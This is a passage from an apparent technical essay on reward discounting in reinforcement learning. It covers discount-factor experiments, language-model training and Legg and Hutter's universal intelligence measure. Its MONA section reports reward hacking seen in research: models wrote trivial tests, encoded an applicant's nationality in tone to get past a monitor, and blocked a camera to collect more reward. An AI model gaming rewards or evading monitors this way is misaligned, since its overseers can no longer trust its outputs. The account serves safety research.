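The theorem rules out a single number for every possible stream, but it still allows comparisons between streams. We could call one stream better than another if its lead in discounted total stays above some positive number as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Swapping the rewards at two dates changes the lead by an amount that shrinks to zero, while raising one reward by 0.1 changes it by almost 0.1, so this rule meets both requirements. In a finite Markov decision process, it compares averages first and then biases. But it can't compare every pair of streams. For example, when we compare the doubling runs of ones and zeros with a constant reward of 1/2, the lead keeps switching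 between the two streams as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

### Is it wrong to discount?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones, calling it "ethically indefensible" to discount them and blaming the practice on a weak imagination. To avoid infinite totals, he assumed a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimised the total shortfall from it. If the highest attainable reward is 1 per cycle, the explorer's total shortfall is 64, the same as its bias without the minus sign. The settler falls short by 0.1 in every cycle, so its total shortfall is infinite.

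Ramsey's objection to discounting concerned a nation, whose present members decide how much to leave to later ones. A program's reward isn't necessarily anyone's enjoyment, so giving it less weight need not wrong anybody. If the reward stands for one person's welfare, heavy discounting may be imprudent, but any loss falls on that same person. The objection also doesn't apply when the discount factor represents the risk of stopping, since the factor then reflects the chance that a reward will arrive at all.

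It does apply to a designer whose program affects other people. If a program manages a reservoir and makes one decision a year with $\gamma = 0.95$, it gives the water supply 100 years from now about 0.6% of the weight of today's.

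## What do experiments with different discount settings show?

Most of the agents discussed so far calculate exactly which actions are best under their discount weights. Real programs usually have to estimate this from limited search or data, and they sometimes do better with a discount factor that doesn't match the task.

### A simulated choice between 4 now and 1,000 later

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated agent that chooses between two actions in every cycle. The first gives a reward of 4 immediately. The second gives 1,000 every sixth time the agent chooses it in a row, and nothing otherwise. Over 200 cycles, always choosing the first gives a total of 792, and always choosing the second gives 33,000. The agent starts with a model of these rules, so it does not have to learn them.

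The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have done best so far. With geometric and hyperbolic weights, it looked 10 cycles ahead and used 10,000 simulations.

Under geometric discounting, the agent always took the 4 when $\gamma$ was 0.4 or lower and always waited when it was 0.6 or higher. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two.

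For hyperbolic discounting, which gives a delay of $j$ cycles the weight $1/(1+\kappa j)$, the researchers varied $\kappa$ from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. The agent waited for the 1,000 when $\kappa$ was below 1.8 and took the 4 when $\kappa$ was 1.8 or higher. At exactly 1.8, the agent planned in every cycle to take the 4 once more and then go for the 1,000, but never did so in 200 cycles.

Lamont and colleagues also tested the power weights $k^{-1.01}$, which make an agent more far-sighted with age. This agent looked 7 cycles ahead and used 100,000 simulations. It took the 4 for about 100 cycles, alternated for a while, and then always waited. Its total was 15,412. The researchers detected no broken plans, as the theory of time consistency predicts for weights tied to dates.

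These patterns fit the theory, but the switching points don't follow from the printed weights. Even at $\kappa = 3$, a reward of 1,000 five cycles from now is worth $1{,}000/16 = 62.5$, while ten rewards of 4 are worth at most 40. An exact planner would therefore wait at every $\kappa$ in the experiment. With the power weights it would wait from the first cycle, when the 1,000 is worth about 164. The simulated agent was more short-sighted than its weights imply, probably because few of its search simulations contained the large reward. After one step towards the 1,000, a random continuation has only a 1 in 32 chance of completing the sequence.

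Steeper weights would make even an exact planner procrastinate. With $1/(1+\kappa j)^2$ and $\kappa = 1.8$, starting towards the 1,000 now is worth 10. Taking one more 4 and then starting is worth $4 + 7.2 = 11.2$, and taking two more before starting is worth 9.9. At every step, the best plan is to take one more 4 and then start, so the agent never starts.

### Why planning with a smaller γ can work better

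Designers often shorten a planner's horizon to save computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can also improve decisions if the agent has learned its model of the environment from little data. The paper distinguishes the discount factor that defines the task from the one the planner uses, which the designer can choose.

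For example, suppose action A pays 0.6 now and action B pays 0.5. Each is equally likely to lead to a good region or a bad one, and the bad region pays 0.05 less per cycle than the good one, forever. A is therefore better by 0.1. But an agent that has tried each action once may have seen B lead to the good region and A to the bad one. If it trusts this experience, it expects B to earn an extra 0.05 in every later cycle. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this imaginary gain adds up to 4.95, so the agent picks B. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it adds up to only 0.05, so the agent correctly picks A.

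Jiang and colleagues explain the effect by counting the policies that could be best for some set of transition probabilities, with the rewards held fixed. At $\gamma = 0$, apart from ties, the only such policy takes the highest immediate reward in every state. This set never shrinks as $\gamma$ rises, and when $\gamma$ is close to 1 it contains almost every policy. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more candidates is more likely to overfit, which means choosing a policy that looks good only because of chance patterns in the data.

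Let $\gamma_{\text{true}}$ be the task's discount factor, $n$ the number of observations of each action in each state, and $N_\gamma$ the number of policies that could be best at the planner's $\gamma$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its loss in discounted total is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{true}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{true}})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A|N_\gamma}{\delta}},$$

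where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead than the task requires, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{true}}$. The second is the cost of the inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. More data therefore favours a higher $\gamma$.

The bound is too loose for choosing $\gamma$ in practice. With 10 states, 2 actions, 20 observations of each action in each state, $\gamma_{\text{true}} = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is at least 99 for every $\gamma$, even though no policy can lose more than 100.

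In the experiments, the researchers generated 1,000 random environments of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each environment, they created 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes (5, 10, 20 and 50 random walks), with 10 steps per walk. They then planned with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss in the real environment. The best $\gamma$ averaged between about 0.45 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. By the $1/(1-\gamma)$ measure, these values give a planning horizon of only two or three cycles, compared with 100 for the true discount factor.

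These environments probably favour short horizons. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly and a planner misses little by ignoring the distant future. Legg and Hutter's explorer, by contrast, has to invest 80 cycles before its rewards improve. In a task like that, a planner with $\gamma = 0.65$ would never make the investment.

Limited search has a similar effect to limited data. Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-search planner an accurate model of a task called RockSample and let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth grew with the number of simulations. Jiang, Singh and Tewari later studied which properties of a task limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate (*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*).

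The 2015 paper uses cross-validation to choose $\gamma$ without knowing the real environment. The planner learns a model from two thirds of the data, then tests the resulting policy on a second model learned from the remaining third. In the random environments, this method came close to the best fixed $\gamma$ for each amount of data.

### How OpenAI Five learned to look further ahead

OpenAI Five was a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps of about 0.133 seconds each. OpenAI (2018) reported raising $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. This increased the delay that halves a reward's weight from 46 seconds to five minutes.

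The final report on the project, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), defines the horizon as the length of a step divided by $1-\gamma$. The horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the ten months of training. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the discount factor for the 840-second horizon as $1 - 1/6300$, or about 0.99984.

At the start of a 45-minute game, a win at the end has a weight of less than $10^{-17}$ with $\gamma = 0.998$. The weight is about 0.2% with 0.9997 and 4% with 0.99984. The networks could still learn with the lowest of these factors because they also received rewards during the game, such as those for collecting resources.

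To test the effect of the horizon, the team took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), raised its win rate against the original agent, but the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

The team later trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch and raised its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five before the planned increase to 840 seconds, so that increase wasn't necessary to reach this level. The horizon test started from a skilled agent, so it doesn't show whether a long horizon would also have worked from the start of training.

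The schedule changed $\gamma$ over days of training, not within a game, so it didn't make the agent abandon its plans the way an agent does when its $\gamma$ rises with age.

### Why language models usually train without discounting

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When the model is trained with reinforcement learning, each token usually counts as one action, and the episode ends with the reply, so the total reward is finite. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for this kind of training set $\gamma = 1$.

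Often the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\gamma = 1$, a correct reply is worth 1 whatever its length. With a lower factor, a correct reply of $T$ tokens is worth $\gamma^{T-1}$, which favors short replies. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct reply is worth 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.0067 after 5,000. A 1,000-token reply that is right 2% of the time therefore has a higher expected return than a 5,000-token reply that is always right.

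*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) also advises against starting with a lower $\gamma$ and raising it towards 1. Discounting would shrink the reward at the end of the reply, which is often the only reward, and raising $\gamma$ during training would keep changing the scale of that reward.

A mild preference for brevity can be useful, though, because long replies cost time and computing power. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* proves that for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the best policies are the shortest among the most successful ones. Write $\gamma = 1-\varepsilon$, and suppose a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its correct replies average $L$ tokens. Its expected discounted reward is approximately

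$$p - \varepsilon\,p\,(L-1).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, any difference in $p$ outweighs the second term, so length matters only when $p$ is equal. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, a correct reply of 10,000 tokens loses about 1% of its reward.

Few researchers have tested other values. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) trained the model Gemma 2 with $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.98$. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 87.13% with $\gamma = 1$ and 88.14% with $\gamma = 0.98$. On MultiArith, an easier set, it was 98.52% and 98.83%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the lower factor did not visibly reduce accuracy.

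*Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) found a clearer difference when training a program to write formulas that predict stock returns. The paper tested discount factors of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, and the program did best at 1 with both training methods. Lower discount factors favour short formulas, so the program may stop before it finds a more complex one that predicts better.

### What agents use when a step is more than a token

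An agent that acts over several turns can have a separate discount factor for turns. *Kevin* (2025) trained a language model to write programs for graphics chips and improve them over several attempts. Each attempt received credit for its own score and, with a discount, for the scores of later attempts, so a poor first attempt was rewarded if it led to a fast program later. *Kevin* tested factors of 0.4 and 0.8, and either added up the discounted scores or took the highest. Adding them with a factor of 0.4 worked best over eight turns, while taking the highest worked better with 0.8 when there were fewer turns.

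A discount factor of 0.4 would be very short-sighted if each step were a token, but here each step is a whole attempt at the program, so the score two attempts later still counts for 16%.

For agents that act over many steps, researchers often use discount factors between 0.99 and 1. *GROW* (2026), which trains models that see and act in open-world games, uses 0.995 for its comparison method. *AdaGamma* (2026) compares a discount factor that varies with the agent's situation to a fixed factor of 0.99 in simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk.

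The best discount factor can differ even between similar tasks. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to reach goals in mazes from recorded data. In the "explore" tasks the recordings come from exploratory movement, while in the "stitch" tasks the agent must combine pieces of short routes. The table gives success rates.

| Maze | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
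|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, large | 65.9% | **87.0%** | 50.8% |
| Stitch, large | **72.7%** | 61.5% | 20.6% |
| Stitch, giant | 10.3% | **56.2%** | 34.4% |

In the stitch tasks, the larger maze needed a higher discount factor, as expected, but 0.995 was never the best choice. The method also ties the number of steps it groups together to $\gamma$, so discounting may not explain the whole difference.

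*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) tested discount factors from 0.9 to 1 when training programs to adjust a search algorithm's settings while it runs. Higher factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

*Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the lowest possible discount factor, $\gamma = 0$, with $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0$, the training algorithm PPO raised the average reward per episode from −15.7 to −3.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same number of steps, the reward fell slightly, from −15.2 to −15.4. Another algorithm, TRPO, showed the same pattern. All other settings were identical, so the higher factor might have worked with different ones.

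### Training with γ = 0 to prevent cheating

These experiments used a low discount factor to make learning easier, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses one for safety. It aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, because an early step can make later ones harder for humans to notice or judge.

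Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks by giving early actions credit for later rewards. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes this credit by setting $\gamma$ to 0. To keep the agent useful for long tasks, an overseer also rewards each action according to how helpful it looks for the future. If $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, the agent chooses each action to maximise

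$$r^I + r^A.$$

The overseer must judge the action without seeing its actual consequences, so an action that sets up a hack earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the action is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both methods. Two of the environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

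In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

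In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model did not do this, and scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

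The third was a simple grid world in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera earns more reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the fully myopic agent did not.

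The result depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the copy's success determined the approval for the first step. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 did not prevent this, because the approval included the later reward.

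#### What MONA costs

A MONA agent will usually earn less measured reward than one that maximises the total. This is no loss when the extra reward comes from cheating, as in the three experiments. But the agent also has no incentive to learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it.

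MONA also doesn't prevent one-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggested better monitoring first. They intended it for more capable systems, whose strategies people may be unable to check.

A compromise is to count the rewards of the next few steps, add the overseer's approval after that, and ignore everything later, whereas a discount factor between 0 and 1 would still give later rewards some weight. In the grid world, longer horizons made cheating more likely. But when the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the agent to solve the task but too short for it to learn to cheat.

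### A trained system can look further ahead than its γ

The discount factor in a training objective determines which rewards an action gets credit for, but it doesn't directly limit how far ahead the trained system plans. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict only the next token, yet write coherent paragraphs. A system trained with $\gamma = 0$ can likewise act in ways whose benefits come much later. MONA removes one incentive for long-term hacks, but a model might still pursue them because of goals it acquired in other training.

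Training an agent on an overseer's approval deliberately widens the gap between the steps its objective covers and the later consequences its behavior takes into account. Suppose a chess program trains with $\gamma = 0$, and an expert rewards each move according to how much it improves the chance of winning. The program learns to sacrifice a queen for a win twenty moves later, although its objective covers only the current move.

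An agent with a high discount factor can also have a short horizon. If a language model trains on single replies with $\gamma = 1$, the last token counts as much as the first, but nothing that happens after the reply counts. An answer that pleases the user now but causes trouble a week later gets the same reward as one that causes none, unless whoever assigns the reward foresees the trouble.

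## Where does discounting go in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence?

Legg and Hutter want one definition of intelligence for all tasks, so they can't pick a discount factor to suit each task. They start from the informal idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To turn this into a number, they have to decide how much each environment and each cycle counts. They explicitly weight the environments but not the cycles.

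### The formula

The universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward, without discounting, of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. The set $E$ contains every environment that is reward-summable (its rewards never total more than 1, whatever the agent does) and whose probabilities a program can compute. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity.

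The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Legg and Hutter number all computable environments and define the complexity of each as the complexity of its number.

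Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so 10 bits give a weight of 1/1,024 and 20 bits give about one millionth. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights at or below 1. Universal intelligence therefore also lies between 0 and 1.

The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should favour the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but it is more complicated. Legg and Hutter want their score to favour agents that use Occam's razor, even though it sometimes fails. In one of their examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when he shoots the player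 for it. An intelligent player learns to say yes and dies in that round, while one who hasn't noticed the pattern may survive by luck. Averaging over many environments reduces the effect of such luck.

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines, but even 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

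No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test.

### From discount weights to a limit on the total

Legg and Hutter reject geometric discounting because it would leave $\gamma$ as a free parameter. They then consider weighting the $i$th reward by $1/i^2$, which avoids a fixed horizon. But the same schedule would still apply to every task, and the first reward would carry $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the total weight.

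Legg and Hutter observe that discounting both keeps the sum of rewards finite and determines how much rewards at different times count. Their final solution keeps the sum finite directly, by limiting the total reward to 1. It needs no separate weights for different times, because each environment's rewards already determine how much early success counts relative to late success.

The Two Coins Game, in which a player guesses the number of heads, is an example. The game originally pays a dollar per win forever, so it isn't reward-summable. To include it, we have to shrink the payments. We could multiply the payment in round $k$ by $0.05 \times 0.95^{k-1}$, which builds in geometric discounting, or by $1/(k(k+1))$. We could also pay one cent per win for 100 rounds and nothing afterwards. Each version is a separate environment with its own complexity, and the formula includes them all. In his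 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) concludes that the set of environments represents "every possible temporal preference".

The discount weights haven't really disappeared, though. Suppose an agent plays a game equally well however small the payments are. If version $d$ multiplies the reward of cycle $k$ by $d_k$ and has complexity $K(d)$, all the versions together contribute

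$$\sum_d 2^{-K(d)}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} d_k\,\mathbf{E}[r_k] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} W_k\,\mathbf{E}[r_k], \qquad W_k = \sum_d 2^{-K(d)}\,d_k.$$

The numbers $W_k$ are ordinary discount weights with a finite sum. Nobody has to choose them by hand, but they depend on the reference machine, because that machine determines which reward schedules have short programs.

These combined weights are more far-sighted than geometric ones. A version that gives reward only in cycle 1,000,000 might need 20 more bits than one that gives reward only in cycle 1, and would then count about a millionth as much. Geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.95$ reduces a reward's weight by the same factor after only 270 cycles. For every computable schedule $d$ whose weights total at most 1, $W_k$ is at least $2^{-K(d)}d_k$, so $d$ can give no cycle, however distant, more than $2^{K(d)}$ times the weight it has here.

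The limit also conflicts with Legg and Hutter's initial assumption that the agent receives signals from a finite set, which would make the set of possible rewards finite too. If the smallest positive reward were 0.01, for example, no environment in $E$ could give a positive reward more than 100 times. Their examples use rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which requires an infinite set.

### Is the limit realistic?

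Legg and Hutter report a common objection to limiting total reward to 1. The limit seems natural for an artificial game such as chess, but if the environment is the universe, we have no reason to expect total reward to stop at 1.

Legg and Hutter reply that the universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the world. In humans this interpretation happens inside the body, as when touching something hot causes pain. But an agent with full control over its rewards could always give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. A more accurate model would therefore have three parts: the agent, the environment, and a separate goal system that assigns rewards based on the state of the environment. The limit would then apply to the goal system, not to the universe. They make the goal system part of the environment only to keep the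 model simple.

This answers the objection about realism, but it brings discounting back. Legg and Hutter suggest geometric or harmonic discounting of the rewards as a simple way to enforce the limit. ("Harmonic" here must mean something like $1/i^2$, because the weights $1/i$ have an infinite sum.) Someone still has to choose a discount schedule for any single environment, and the formula avoids this choice only because it averages over all environments.

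Discounting also has a third function, which Legg and Hutter don't mention. It guarantees that a best policy exists. Legg defines the upper limit of machine intelligence as the highest score any agent can reach, and says that a version of AIXI without discounting reaches it. But the set $E$ includes the postponement example, where the agent can always get a slightly larger reward by waiting, so the condition in Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem fails for the whole mixture of environments. The scores still have a least upper bound, but the theorem no longer guarantees that any agent reaches it.

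### Does the score allow time to learn?

Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects that the score adds up rewards from the first step, "with no time to learn". He points out that we allow people time to learn before we judge their intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples illustrates the problem. An agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting in cycle $k$ earns $2^{-k-4}$. Climbing in cycle $k$ earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next cycle and earns $2^{-(k+1)}$. An agent that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/4 in cycle 2, 1/16 in cycle 4 and so on, for a total of 1/3. An agent that always rests earns 1/16, or 0.0625. An agent that rests for 10 cycles, works out that climbing is better and then climbs at every opportunity earns 0.0628, so its discovery hardly affects its score.

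The payments in this example halve every cycle, as under geometric discounting with $\gamma = 0.5$. If resting instead paid $\frac{1}{16k(k+1)}$ and sliding paid $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$, the agent that always rests would still earn 0.0625, the late learner would earn 0.100, and the agent that climbs from the start would earn 0.307. How much time an agent has to learn therefore depends on the payment schedule, and universal intelligence averages over fast and slow schedules.

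Before Hibbard's paper, Legg and Hutter had explained why they don't want to ignore the learning period. They ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but lacks an adult's knowledge, is as intelligent as the adult. In their view, solving a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, because an agent could try a vast number of solutions until one works. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to adapt and learn as quickly as possible, given the constraints of the problem.

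This is a good reason to count the learning period, but not to give so much weight to actions the agent takes before it has had any chance to learn. If we ignored the learning period, an agent that needs a billion attempts would score as highly as one that needs ten. But in the first cycle of the slide game, the agent doesn't know what either action does, and no learning method can help it yet.

Hibbard proposes a different measure, based on a guessing game. In each round the agent and its opponent choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and the agent wins if the numbers match. The agent passes against an opponent if it wins every round from some point on, regardless of earlier losses. In one version of the measure, the opponents are machines with a limited number of internal states. The four simplest are one that always plays 0, one that always plays 1, one that copies the agent's previous number,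 and one that plays the opposite of that number. An agent's intelligence is the largest $m$ for which it passes against every opponent with at most $m$ states.

Hibbard then adds a second number, the time $t$ by which the agent has learned to beat all these opponents. Faster learning therefore counts in his measure, but only when comparing agents that eventually reach the same level $m$.

There are other ways to give an agent more time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines the score as the policy's value from a chosen time $t_0$. A later $t_0$ allows some unscored practice, but someone has to choose $t_0$. Legg reports that Peter Dayan suggested letting agents keep their memory from one test environment to the next. An agent could then learn which kinds of environment get more weight under the reference machine.

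#### Complex environments count for little

Hibbard also objects that success in complex environments, where most agents struggle, counts too little toward the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes the same point, noting that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those with a complexity of at most 100 determine almost the entire score. Like the weights of distant cycles, the weights of complex environments have a finite sum, so their tail becomes negligible. Legg accepts the strange consequence that a program that can only learn to predict sequences such as 0000… and 1111… has a higher universal intelligence than the chess computer Deep Blue.

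### A lookup table can score almost as well as AIXI

Leike and Hutter study a version of universal intelligence with explicit discounting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 in each cycle, the discount weights have a finite sum, and each environment $\nu$ has a positive weight $w_\nu$. The score is

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu,$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is now the usual discounted value. The symbol $\xi$ (xi) stands for the weighted mixture of all the environments, so the score is the policy's value in that mixture. By definition, AIXI has the highest score if it uses the same mixture as its initial beliefs.

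AIXI isn't computable, but Theorem 11 shows that a computable agent can score almost as well. For any small $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $k$ such that the cycles after $k$ carry less than the fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total discount weight. Given any policy, a new agent can follow a table of what that policy does after every possible history in its first $k$ cycles, then repeat one arbitrary action forever. By the truncation bound, the two agents' values differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every environment, so their weighted averages do too.

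At $\gamma = 0.95$, a table for 90 cycles is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even with only two possible combinations of observation and reward per cycle, the table needs $2^{90}-1$ entries, far too many to store. The theorem shows that a suitable table exists, but there is no general method for filling it in, because no program can calculate what AIXI would do.

Legg and Hutter had already discussed lookup tables in reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. They wrote that they don't care how an agent works, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter's agent is a more serious problem for the score, because it doesn't keep succeeding. If a cycle lasts one second, the agent can behave brilliantly for a minute and a half and then repeat the same action forever,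 and this lowers its score by less than 0.01.

The original version of the score has a similar weakness. If an agent's rewards never total more than 1, the amount it expects to earn after cycle $k$ shrinks to zero as $k$ grows, so a long enough table loses less than $\varepsilon$ in this version too. But the required length depends on the policy. If a policy earns all its reward in cycle 1,000,000, its table has to cover a million cycles.

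### One action can decide the score

In their Remark 12, Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every cycle, and the other to "hell", a reward of 0 in every cycle. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and use the ordinary mixture for the remaining 0.001. Every agent that starts with the action leading to heaven then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

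The weights still count as universal, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. A reference machine could produce them if we choose programs by tossing a coin for each bit. The machine runs the heaven-or-hell environment unless the program starts with ten 1s, in which case it ignores those bits and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The heaven-or-hell environment then has a probability of $1 - 2^{-10}$, or slightly more than 0.999. Every ordinary program still works but is ten bits longer.

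Discounting doesn't cause this result, because the rewards in heaven and hell never change, so the value is 1 or 0 under any discount weights. The result depends on an action that can't be undone and on a machine designed to favour one environment. On a more ordinary machine, a copy of the environment with the two actions swapped would have about the same weight. Each first action would be right in one of the two environments and wrong in the other, so the effects would roughly cancel.

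### How truncation helps the reference machine decide the ranking

Leike and Hutter prove more generally that we can give any computable policy a score close to the maximum by changing the reference machine. They first show how to make AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$, such as one that does nothing.

They construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. AIXI's new beliefs combine this environment and the ordinary mixture in the ratio $1 : \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small positive number. While AIXI follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations and rewards, so it never gets any evidence against the threat. Departing from $\pi$ has a value of at most

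$$\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, AIXI is about 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, so departing is worth less than 0.01. It therefore follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to be worth more than 0.01 from then on. Leike and Hutter call these beliefs a "dogmatic prior".

After a bad enough history, however, the value of $\pi$ might fall below $\delta$, and AIXI might then stop following $\pi$. Lowering $\delta$ would help, but over an endless life there are infinitely many histories, and the value of $\pi$ could come arbitrarily close to zero, in which case no single $\delta$ would be small enough for all of them.

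Leike and Hutter solve this problem by truncating at a cycle $k$ after which less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight remains. Only finitely many histories can occur within $k$ cycles, and $\pi$ has a positive value after each of them, so these values have a positive minimum. If $\delta$ is below that minimum, AIXI follows $\pi$ for all $k$ cycles. Whatever it does later changes its value by less than $\varepsilon$ in any environment. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threat has to work for only 90 cycles.

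This has two consequences for the score:

- AIXI can score close to the minimum. Theorem 11 guarantees that some computable policy scores almost as badly as possible. An AIXI whose beliefs come from a different machine can imitate that policy for long enough to score almost as badly.
- Any computable policy can score close to the maximum. If we measure intelligence with the dogmatic weights, AIXI with the same weights has the highest score. But it imitates $\pi$ for $k$ cycles, so $\pi$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of it, even if $\pi$ does nothing at all.

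Legg had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's machines are specially designed, so their results don't refute this. But Legg also wrote that nobody had found an elegant way to single out the right machine, and without a way to choose one, the formula doesn't give a unique ranking.

The same proof doesn't work for the original score because, for any $k$, an environment could give all its reward after cycle $k$. But that score also depends on the machine. We could choose a machine that gives almost all the weight to an environment where one first action earns an immediate reward of 1 and any other earns nothing. An agent that takes that action would then score much higher than one that doesn't, and swapping the effects of the two agents' first actions would reverse their ranking.

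### Later versions

Later authors have used both versions of the score. Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) puts $\gamma^i$ back into the formula to make clear that the sum converges. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) follows Legg and Hutter in leaving any discounting to the environments, but allows negative rewards.

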